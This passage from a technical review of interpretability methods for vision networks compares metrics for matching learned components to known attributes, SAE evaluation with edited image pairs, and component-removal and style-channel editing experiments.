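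These methods and images are old and simple, and the study tried only six strengths per objective, so the percentages may not carry over to current networks. The seed still matters for any claim about a single component, because a stripe detector that seems to appear in one training run may not appear in a second run with the same settings. Zeng shows a single grid of correlations and no repeated runs.

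### Tasks that need only a few factors

Class labels provide information that images alone lack, and the classes change from episode to episode. Lachapelle and colleagues proved that varied tasks can determine the individual components if each task depends on only a few factors and the method looks for classifiers with few nonzero weights.

Suppose a task in the two-factor example depends on stripes alone. The classifier's weights are $(1, 0)$ with unrotated components and $(0.71, -0.71)$ after a 45° rotation. The predictions are identical, but the second classifier needs two components instead of one. The sum of the absolute weights, called the $L_1$ norm, is 1 for the first classifier and 1.41 for the second, so a penalty on it favours the unrotated components. The sum of the squared weights is 1 in both cases, so a penalty on that sum does not change with rotation.

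The theorem covers the case of infinitely many tasks. Training must find features that fit every task perfectly, with no more nonzero columns of weights per task than the true solution has. Under certain conditions, each learned component is then one of the true factors multiplied by a constant, though the components may come in any order. The factors may be correlated, and they need not contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

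The mild conditions are that the features and the task weights vary in enough directions. These alone determine the features only up to a linear mixture. Two further conditions remove the mixing, but both could fail in ordinary image collections.

First, tasks that use the same factors must weight them differently. If every task that involves stripes and redness weights them equally, a single component for "stripes plus redness" would serve all those tasks with one weight instead of two. Second, for each factor, the tasks that don't use it must together use all the other factors. This condition fails if, for example, every task that uses contrast also uses stripes, because then no task without stripes uses contrast. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that some groups of factors would then remain mixed. This resembles the problem of confounders, except that the attributes occur together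 in tasks instead of images.

They tested the idea on 3D Shapes, a set of synthetic images that Debole and colleagues called Shapes3d. For each task they drew a few random weights and computed the label as a weighted sum of the true factors, plus noise. Except under very strong penalties, all the methods found features that were linear mixtures of the true factors. With a well-chosen $L_1$ penalty, the individual components also matched the factors, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Penalising squared weights and then applying ICA worked much worse when the correlation was strong, because ICA assumes independent factors.

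This is a favourable test, since the tasks were built to satisfy the theory. The result also depends on the strength of the penalty, and Lachapelle and colleagues did not find a way to choose it without knowing the factors. Checking the fit on new data doesn't help, because mixed and unmixed components can fit equally well. Lachapelle and colleagues also tried sparse classifiers on miniImageNet, the few-shot benchmark. A sparsity of around 30% did not lower accuracy, but miniImageNet has no known factors, so the experiment can't show what the features match.

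Zeng's method has varied tasks but lacks sparsity, because every component receives a cosine score that is almost never exactly zero, and no penalty pushes small scores to zero. An $L_1$ penalty on the class weights would be more promising than the orthogonality penalty for separating attributes, provided that the classes depend on small and varied sets of attributes.

There is some evidence that networks represent objects in this sparse way. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that a feature vector is approximately a sum of directions, one for each attribute the object has. In their account, different models share the list of attributes but not the directions. They trained SAEs on various models and found that the resulting sparse features were typically more similar across models than the original features were.

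That makes it reasonable to look for attributes as directions, using methods that favour sparsity, but it gives little reason to expect them in single units or in an arbitrary set of components that spans the right space. Their account also allows more attributes than there are entries in the feature vector, and then the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Similarity between models does not show that a shared direction has the right name, because separate networks can learn the same shortcut.

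### Scoring components against known factors

Synthetic images avoid the labelling errors of the previous section, because the researcher knows every factor exactly. The remaining difficulty is how to summarise a whole grid of correlations between components and factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different component, chooses the pairing with the highest total, and averages. For $d$ factors and as many components,

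$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left| r(z_i, a_{\pi(i)}) \right|,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. Lachapelle and colleagues used this score on 3D Shapes.

The mutual information gap (MIG) instead measures whether a factor has one clearly best component. The mutual information $I(z_i; a_j)$ is the amount by which knowing a component's activation reduces uncertainty about a factor. MIG takes the largest and second-largest values for each factor, divides the difference by the factor's total uncertainty $H(z_i)$, and averages:

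$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{I(z_i; a_{(1)}) - I(z_i; a_{(2)})}{H(z_i)}.$$

Two other scores use models trained to predict the factors from all the components. One is $R^2$ averaged over the factors. The other, DCI-D, measures whether each component is important for predicting only one factor. It is the disentanglement score in a set of three.

The scores differ greatly in the two-factor example. The DCI-D scores in the table use the absolute weights in the formulas for $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the measure of importance.

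| Rotation | MCC | DCI-D | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

If the factors are normally distributed, MIG is also 0 at 45°, because both components are equally informative about each factor. The rotation doesn't change $R^2$. For two independent factors, the lowest MCC a rotation can produce is 0.71, though that may look like a fairly good match. MCC doesn't fall further because beyond 45° each component is matched to the other factor instead.

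Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores systematically. They computed the components from the factors with chosen formulas, so they knew whether each set was mixed and could attribute any wrong score to the metric, not to training. The choice of metric matters because researchers often report only one. Among 62 recent papers on recovering hidden factors, Joshi and colleagues found 25 that used MCC, nine that used $R^2$ and two that used DCI.

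When the factors are correlated, MCC can be far too generous. Suppose that two components are $z_1 + \varepsilon z_2$ and $\varepsilon z_1 + z_2$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and that the factors have a correlation of $\rho$. Joshi and colleagues show that each component's correlation with its own factor is

$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.99 when $\rho = 0.9$. The components are equally mixed in both cases, but the correlated factors are so similar that a mixture of them resembles both. In the paper's experiments, MCC for mixed components reached 0.97.

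MIG errs in the opposite direction, by scoring good components too low. In experiments with at least five factors and components that matched them perfectly, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. If crown colour and forehead colour nearly always agree, a perfect crown-colour component is also very informative about the forehead, so the gap MIG measures between the best component and the second best almost disappears. Even the initial 0.8 was too low, since the components were perfect and the factors independent.

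Correlations between bird attributes could therefore explain a low MIG or a high MCC. Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ for correlated factors. It is the most stable of these scores, but it measures how well the components together predict a factor, not whether any one of them matches it. They also found that DCI-D fell almost to zero with even moderate mixing, so a low value doesn't distinguish moderately mixed components from useless ones.

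MCC can also be misleadingly high when there are fewer components than factors, because it averages only over matched pairs. When Joshi and colleagues kept only one of ten factors and matched it perfectly with a single component, MCC was 1.0. If the factors are independent, $R^2$ correctly falls to about 0.1 in this case. The paper is inconsistent about DCI-D. It proves that DCI-D approaches 1 as the sample grows, but according to the experiment's caption, DCI-D declines steadily as factors disappear.

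The metrics make different errors when there are more components than factors, as is usual with SAEs. Hue is a circle, so a network might represent it with two components, the sine and cosine of an angle. Together they determine the hue exactly, but neither correlates perfectly with it. When Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over several components in this way, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two components per factor to about 0.65 with ten. DCI-D handled this case correctly but overrated linear mixtures of factors. Its score for those rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many components as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many.

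Finally, MCC searches for the best pairing, so it can give pure noise a high score. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random components with half as many components as images, and they warn against using MCC when the ratio of components $m$ to images $n$ exceeds about 0.1. But their own approximation for the chance score, $\sqrt{2 \ln(m)/n}$, doesn't depend on that ratio alone. It gives 0.48 for ten components and 20 images, but only 0.04 for 4,096 components and 10,000 images, although the ratio is similar. The reported 0.83 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to small samples, but under the exact distribution, the best of ten chance correlations over 20 images is only about 0.42.

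Their advice to score random components, with the same numbers of components, factors and images, is sound whichever figure is right. The AlexNet rotation test would be a useful second baseline because rotated components, unlike noise, keep all the information in the learned ones.

The experiments did not include discrete factors, so the exact figures may not apply to yes/no attributes such as "striped", although the reasons for the main errors do. For example, when two yes/no attributes usually occur together, a mixed component will correlate more strongly with each of them, and the gap that MIG measures will shrink.

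## Changing the attribute or the component

Most of the tests so far leave the images and the network unchanged, so an unrecorded confounder can always explain the result. Researchers can rule out many confounders by intervening. They can change one attribute in an image and measure the component's response, which tests whether the component encodes that attribute. To test whether the network uses the component, they can remove or alter it and measure the effect on the network's output.

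Zeng's toy figures would have made it easy to test components by changing an attribute or deleting a component, but Zeng's paper reports neither test. A program can redraw a red triangle in blue without changing its shape, size or position. A component for red should then respond less, and a component for triangles should respond as before. Deleting a component tests whether the classifier uses it. This takes only arithmetic, because the score for class $c$ is a sum, and deleting component $e_n$ subtracts exactly $z_n^c\,(e_n \cdot \phi(x))$. Deletion would reveal little about whether a component matches a name, because deleting one that mixes "red" with "triangle" would still change the scores of classes that depend on colour.

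### Pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute

Photographs are much harder to edit than coloured shapes. Bader and colleagues generated images of birds with unusual attributes, but not of the same bird before and after a change. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues built two collections of before-and-after pairs to test SAE latents.

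The first, synCUB, starts from CUB's photographs. The researchers gave Flux2, an image-editing model, a photograph of a bird to edit and a reference picture of the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They instructed it to keep the bird's identity, pose and background. Each edit therefore removes one attribute (a solid breast) and adds another (a spotted one). The collection has 2,933 pairs of original and edited images and covers 43 attributes.

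The second, synCOCO, uses everyday scenes from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. The researchers used Flux2 to erase every object of one kind from each scene, such as all the umbrellas. They did not try to add objects, because a car in place of a dining table would look absurd. The test works the same way for objects as for attributes.

Many edits failed. For synCOCO, people reviewed 3,992 of the 9,000 generated pairs and accepted 2,534 (63%). For synCUB, they reviewed only the 54% of pairs that an attribute classifier had flagged as suspicious, and removed about 8% of those. The researchers later re-examined 150 flagged and 150 unflagged synCUB pairs without knowing which were which, and rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the others. If the second review was more accurate, over a tenth of the pairs in synCUB are faulty.

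### Matching latents singly and in groups

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 for the original CUB and COCO images. They used four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, and counted a latent as "on" whenever its activation was above zero. Their first method matched each attribute to the single latent with the highest F1 score.

Their second method, fully-binary matching pursuit (FBMP), usually gave each attribute up to three latents. It picks the latent that best fits the attribute's labels, sets aside the labelled images that this latent covers, and then looks for the latent that best fits the rest. It stops early if F1 no longer improves. The group counts as on if any of its latents is on. The version that the researchers recommend ranks latents by

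$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of images with the attribute on which the latent is on, $FN$ the number with the attribute on which it is off, and $FP$ the number of false alarms. A false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, because another latent in the group can make up for a miss but cannot undo a false alarm.

Suppose ten images show stripes. Latent A is on for six of them and no other images. Latent B is on for the other four and for one image without stripes. Latent C is on for nine of the ten and for four images without stripes. The first method chooses C, with an F1 of 0.78. FBMP starts with A, which has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for C. It then adds B, and the pair has an F1 of 0.95.

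Klotz and colleagues motivate grouping latents with the example of an SAE that splits "striped belly" into one latent for stripes and another for bellies. FBMP can't handle that case, because the group would be on for anything with stripes and for any belly, striped or not. FBMP is better suited to an SAE with separate latents for the striped bellies of different birds.

### The TAPAScore

The edited pairs test whether these matches hold when only the attribute changes. Let $g_a(x)$ be 1 if the group for attribute $a$ is on for image $x$, and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat{x}$ be the edited copy of $x$. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

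$$\text{TAPAScore} = \text{mean}\left[g_{\text{add}}(\hat{x}) - g_{\text{add}}(x)\right] - \text{mean}\left[g_{\text{rem}}(\hat{x}) - g_{\text{rem}}(x)\right],$$

with both means taken over all pairs. If, in 100 pairs, the group for the added attribute switches on 40 times and off 5 times, the first mean is 0.35. If the group for the removed attribute switches off 30 times and on 10 times, the second is −0.20, and the score is 0.55. The maximum is 2 on synCUB, but only 1 on synCOCO, where nothing is added.

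The subtraction gives some protection against editing artefacts. If Flux2's edits tended to switch latents on regardless of the attribute, both means would rise by similar amounts and the effect would largely cancel. SynCOCO lacks this protection, so if erasing any object tended to switch latents off, even latents unrelated to the object would get a positive score.

Klotz and colleagues checked their scores on an untrained SAE and on random activations. The TAPAScore was near zero for both, on birds and on everyday scenes. This also suggests that general editing artefacts did not contribute much to the score. The matching score also fell clearly, but not to zero. Three established measures were worse at distinguishing trained SAEs from these controls. One, which compares the images that activate each latent, hardly changed, and another did not separate the conditions on CUB, the bird dataset.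 The third, which measures whether images that were neighbours before the SAE remain neighbours after it, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The trained and untrained SAEs differ more clearly here than trained SAEs and random baselines did in the studies of language models. The untrained SAE received the same CLIP features as the trained ones, and its latents went through the same search for matches, so the result is evidence that training an SAE finds directions that respond to attributes better than random directions do.

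Trained SAEs of all types still did much worse than supervised classifiers. For this comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression for each attribute on the original features and put its yes/no outputs through the same matching procedure. CLIP's features therefore contain attribute information that no small group of latents captures.

### Larger dictionaries match better and respond worse

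The most important result came from TopK SAEs, which here kept the 32 highest activations for each image and set the rest to zero. On birds, using CLIP's features, their latents matched the labels better as the number of latents grew, up to 2,048, but their response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. A researcher who looked only at the labels would have chosen an SAE whose latents responded poorly when the attribute changed.

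Chance alone doesn't explain the better matches, because Klotz and colleagues subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE, which also rises with size. Larger SAEs may match better because they have room for more specialised latents. A latent that recognises cardinals would match "red crown" well on CUB, but it might stay active if one cardinal's crown were repainted. An untrained SAE would have few such latents, so subtracting its score would not remove their contribution.

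This pattern did not hold in every case. For two other types of SAE, matches on birds were best at 512 latents (BatchTopK) and 256 latents (Matryoshka), and the response to edits changed with size in much the same way. For JumpReLU, the response with groups stayed roughly level. On everyday scenes, matches stopped improving at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and the response to edits then declined for every type except Matryoshka. Most of these declines were milder with DINOv2's features. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized SAEs as the best compromise.

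The researchers also asked whether SAEs with better matches had higher TAPAScores. On birds they did, with every matching method. On everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero for groups and negative for single latents. The comparison had only 24 data points, one for each combination of four SAE types and six sizes. Because each point was a whole SAE, the comparison doesn't show whether, within one SAE, the latent with the best match is also the one most likely to respond to an edit.

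### What the edited pairs can miss

The TAPAScore only records whether latents are on or off, so an activation that falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as no change, while one that falls from 0.1 to 0 counts as a full response. In a TopK SAE, an edit can also switch a latent off by raising the activation of a competing latent. Klotz and colleagues defend the on/off rule by arguing that a latent whose strength distinguishes several attributes is insufficiently disentangled. When they matched latents to attributes using the full activations, the matches responded less well to edits, but they still measured that response with the on/off TAPAScore.

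The score also doesn't measure what happens to other attributes. In a separate measurement, the researchers found that groups matched to attributes the edit had not targeted switched on or off in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these rates low, but CUB has 312 attributes, and if the 21% rate applied to all of them, a single edit would switch about 65 unrelated groups. The number of latents involved may be far smaller, because groups can share latents. The edits may also have changed other parts of the bird, which could explain some of the switching.

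Poor labels also affect the test, because the labels determine which latents it examines. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that most activated the matched latents showed birds with orange underparts, so these latents may respond to orange anywhere on the bird. For "purple underparts", which few birds in CUB have, none of the top four images had the attribute. If such a group of latents doesn't respond to an edit, the SAE may still have a suitable latent that the matching missed.

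### Removing attribute nodes from AlexNet

A group that responds to edits might still have no effect on what the network does. An early attempt to test use came from Escorcia, Niebles and Ghanem, in *On the Relationship between Visual Attributes and Convolutional Networks* (2015). They ran 9,600 ImageNet photographs with labels for 25 attributes through AlexNet and recorded all of its roughly 660,000 activations, which they called nodes. For each attribute, they then looked for a weighted sum of activations that reproduced the labels:

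$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{9600} (w \cdot x_i - l_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w \rVert_1 \le \mu,$$

where $x_i$ lists the activations for image $i$ and $l_i$ is its label. The limit on the sum of the absolute weights makes most of them zero. The nodes with nonzero weights became the "attribute centric nodes" for that attribute.

Escorcia and colleagues first measured the fit on the same images they had used to find the weights. With $\mu = 10$, which selected about 3,000 nodes, the average AUC was 51%. Guessing gives 50%, though they call this result "still quite high". The AUC became almost perfect by $\mu = 200$, which selected 1.2% of the 660,000 nodes. Although that is a small share, it gives the fit about 7,900 adjustable weights for 9,600 images, enough that it could reproduce much of even a random set of labels.

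Their second experiment avoided this problem by choosing the weights and $\mu$ on some images and testing on others. The average AUC was 89.0%, so AlexNet's activations do predict attributes on new images. Linear classifiers using only layer fc7 reached 87.7% and did better than the sparse fit on shapes (90.9% against 88.8%). Most of the information is thus available in one late layer, and including the other layers helps mainly with colours and textures.

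Attributes that often occur together, such as "furry" and "brown", tended to have similar weights. Escorcia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network encodes such attributes together efficiently, but attributes with similar labels would get similar weights however the network encoded them.

To test whether AlexNet uses the nodes selected for the 25 attributes, the researchers set them all to zero and measured how often the correct class was among the network's top five guesses. For comparison, they removed the same number of random nodes from each layer, and repeated this ten times. Removing the attribute nodes reduced accuracy more than removing random nodes did, in some cases by over 20 percentage points. Above $\mu = 100$, the selection covered about 20% of the whole network and over 80% of the nodes in two of its late layers, and removing these nodes left the network unable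 to recognise anything.

The comparison isn't fair, although matching the random nodes by layer was a good precaution. AlexNet sets negative values to zero, so a random selection may include many nodes that are zero on nearly every image, and removing those has no effect. The fit tends to select nodes that vary, because a constant node cannot predict a label. Nodes selected to predict shuffled labels would have been a better control. If removing them did less damage than removing the attribute nodes, the difference would be more likely to come from the attributes.

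The effects on individual classes are more informative. When Escorcia and colleagues removed the nodes for "black", "brown" and "furry", average precision fell by 0.50 for the indri (a lemur) and by 0.38 for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but rose by 0.04 for bathtubs. Removing the nodes for "green", "red", "orange" and "yellow" reduced precision most for butternut squash (−0.50) and pomegranates (−0.42). One would predict these specific effects if the network used the nodes to recognise classes with those attributes.

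The American chameleon, usually a green lizard, was one exception. It was among the classes least affected by removing the colour nodes, and its precision rose by 0.05. The "furry" nodes may also include some that respond to the faces or outlines of mammals, and removing those would harm the same classes.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

Escorcia and colleagues removed many nodes at once, so their results don't show how much each one mattered. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced COAR, a method that estimates how much each component matters from thousands of random removals. They applied it to several networks, including a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters.

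For each image, they set a random 5% of the filters to zero and recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. They repeated this 100,000 times with different random selections, then fitted a weight $w_i$ for each filter and a constant $b$ so that

$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} w_i.$$

On new random selections, the predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. The simplest alternative, removing each filter alone and adding up the effects, gave predictions with a correlation of only 0.34. The effect of removing a filter alone is therefore a poor guide to its effect when other filters are missing too.

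Shah and colleagues also used the weights to choose which filters to remove. Removing eight of the 22,720 cut accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left other classes largely unaffected. This shows that the network relies on those eight filters to recognize the fences, but not whether the filters respond to wire, diamond shapes or something else.

Another of their experiments more closely tests a specific attribute. They trained a smaller network on photographs in which half of the aeroplanes had a blue square added, so it learned to treat the square as a sign of an aeroplane. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers took ten images, each with and without the square, and used COAR to find filters whose removal would correct the errors. Removing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy on images with the square to 84% and changed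 accuracy on other images by no more than one percentage point.

In this experiment, the attribute is known exactly, the images in each pair differ only in that attribute, and removing the filters has the predicted effect on new images. This is strong evidence that the network uses the square through those filters as a group. It doesn't show that each filter is a "blue square detector", because the researchers chose the filters for their effect on the output and did not measure how each one responded to the square.

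### How removals can mislead

Redundancy can hide a component's role. Suppose the zebra score is the larger of two components' activations, and both are 5 when an image shows stripes. Removing either component leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. COAR only partly solves this. If each component has a 5% chance of removal, both are rarely removed at once, and the best linear fit predicts that removing both will lower the score by about 0.5 instead of 5.

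The opposite error occurs when removing a component produces activations that the network never encounters. Shah and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero shifts the network's activations away from their usual values rather than truly removing the component from the computation. For example, a component might have an activation between 9.5 and 10.5 for every image and add it directly to the zebra score. Its effect on the score then differs by at most 1 between any two images. Yet setting it to zero lowers the score by about 10, which might suggest that the component is essential for recognising zebras. Replacing the activation with its average, here about 10, would change the score by about 0.5 at most.

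A filter that detects all kinds of edges may be important for recognising zebras, but also for recognising chairs and teapots. Researchers therefore need to test how removing a component affects classes that lack the attribute, and compare the damage with what happens when they remove other components that are just as active.

A more informative test combines both interventions. Suppose a zebra photograph has a zebra score of 10, and painting out the stripes lowers it to 4. The researcher then runs the edited photograph again, but sets the supposed stripe component to the activation it had on the original. If the score rises to 8, restoring the component recovers four of the six lost points. If the score stays at 4, the component either did not change with the edit or had no effect on the score by itself. The component did have the restored activation on the original photograph, but the combination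 with the other activations may still be unusual.

### Altering a network that generates images

In a network that generates images, researchers can alter a component and look for the attribute in the new image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) did this in *StyleSpace Analysis* with StyleGAN2, which turns random numbers into realistic faces. The components they altered are "style channels", each a single number that adjusts one feature map in the generator.

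Wu and colleagues first looked for channels associated with an attribute, such as grey hair. They used attribute classifiers trained on CelebA to select 1,000 generated faces that strongly showed the attribute. For each of 6,048 channels, they calculated how far its values on these faces were from its overall average, and how consistent the difference was. They used these results to rank the channels, then altered each of the top 30 and judged the resulting images by eye.

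For 16 of 26 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute without obvious side effects. The channel most strongly associated with the attribute worked for 14 of these, just over half of all the attributes tested. Most of the ten failures involved attributes that occur together with others in the photographs used to train the generator. "High cheekbones", for instance, was correlated with smiling. There was also no single channel for "young", but there were separate ones for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair.

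Wu and colleagues measured side effects by increasing the target attribute by a fixed amount and recording how much the classifier scores for the other attributes changed, in units of each score's standard deviation. Altering single channels changed these scores less than two earlier editing methods did, for all three attributes they compared. However, the classifiers had learned some of the same correlations as the generator, so the lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man and the grey-hair classifier could miss grey hair on a woman. Trivial changes in hair texture or background also altered the scores slightly, and large alterations produced unrealistic faces whose scores were unpredictable.

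The researchers dealt with this by measuring changes in the scores instead of using yes/no answers, keeping alterations small, and estimating the noise from nearly identical copies of each face. But if a lipstick classifier responds partly to gender, a channel that makes a face more feminine will still raise the lipstick score, even if the lips stay the same.

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained an SAE on such a model's activations, then used 1,000 images per attribute to learn which latents to shift. They divided the change in the target attribute's classifier score by the average change in the other attributes' scores. The ratio was 4.5 for "smiling" but only 1.06 for "big nose", so the nose edits changed the other scores almost as much as the nose score. They did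 not standardise the scores, so part of the difference could come from the classifiers' scales. Because the method uses the attribute to choose and combine the latents, even a high ratio doesn't show that the SAE found a latent for smiling on its own.

Generators can also help to test a classifier. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes training a generator using information from a classifier, so that the generator's channels capture attributes relevant to the classifier's decisions. Altering a channel changes an attribute in the image, and the classifier's output then shows whether it relies on that attribute. This test doesn't identify the component inside the classifier that carries the attribute.

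The effect of an alteration can depend heavily on where researchers make it. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied Janus-Pro, a model that generates an image as a sequence of 576 small pieces, starting from the top. A linear classifier could read an object's colour from the model's activations with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Huang then tried to override the colour in the prompt, for instance to turn a blue car red, by adding a direction for the new colour to the activations. This worked in 26.7% of trials when he altered the activations for only the first pieces, about as often as adding a random direction. It worked nearly every time when he altered them for the whole sequence. The first experiment alone might have suggested that the colour direction had no effect on the image.
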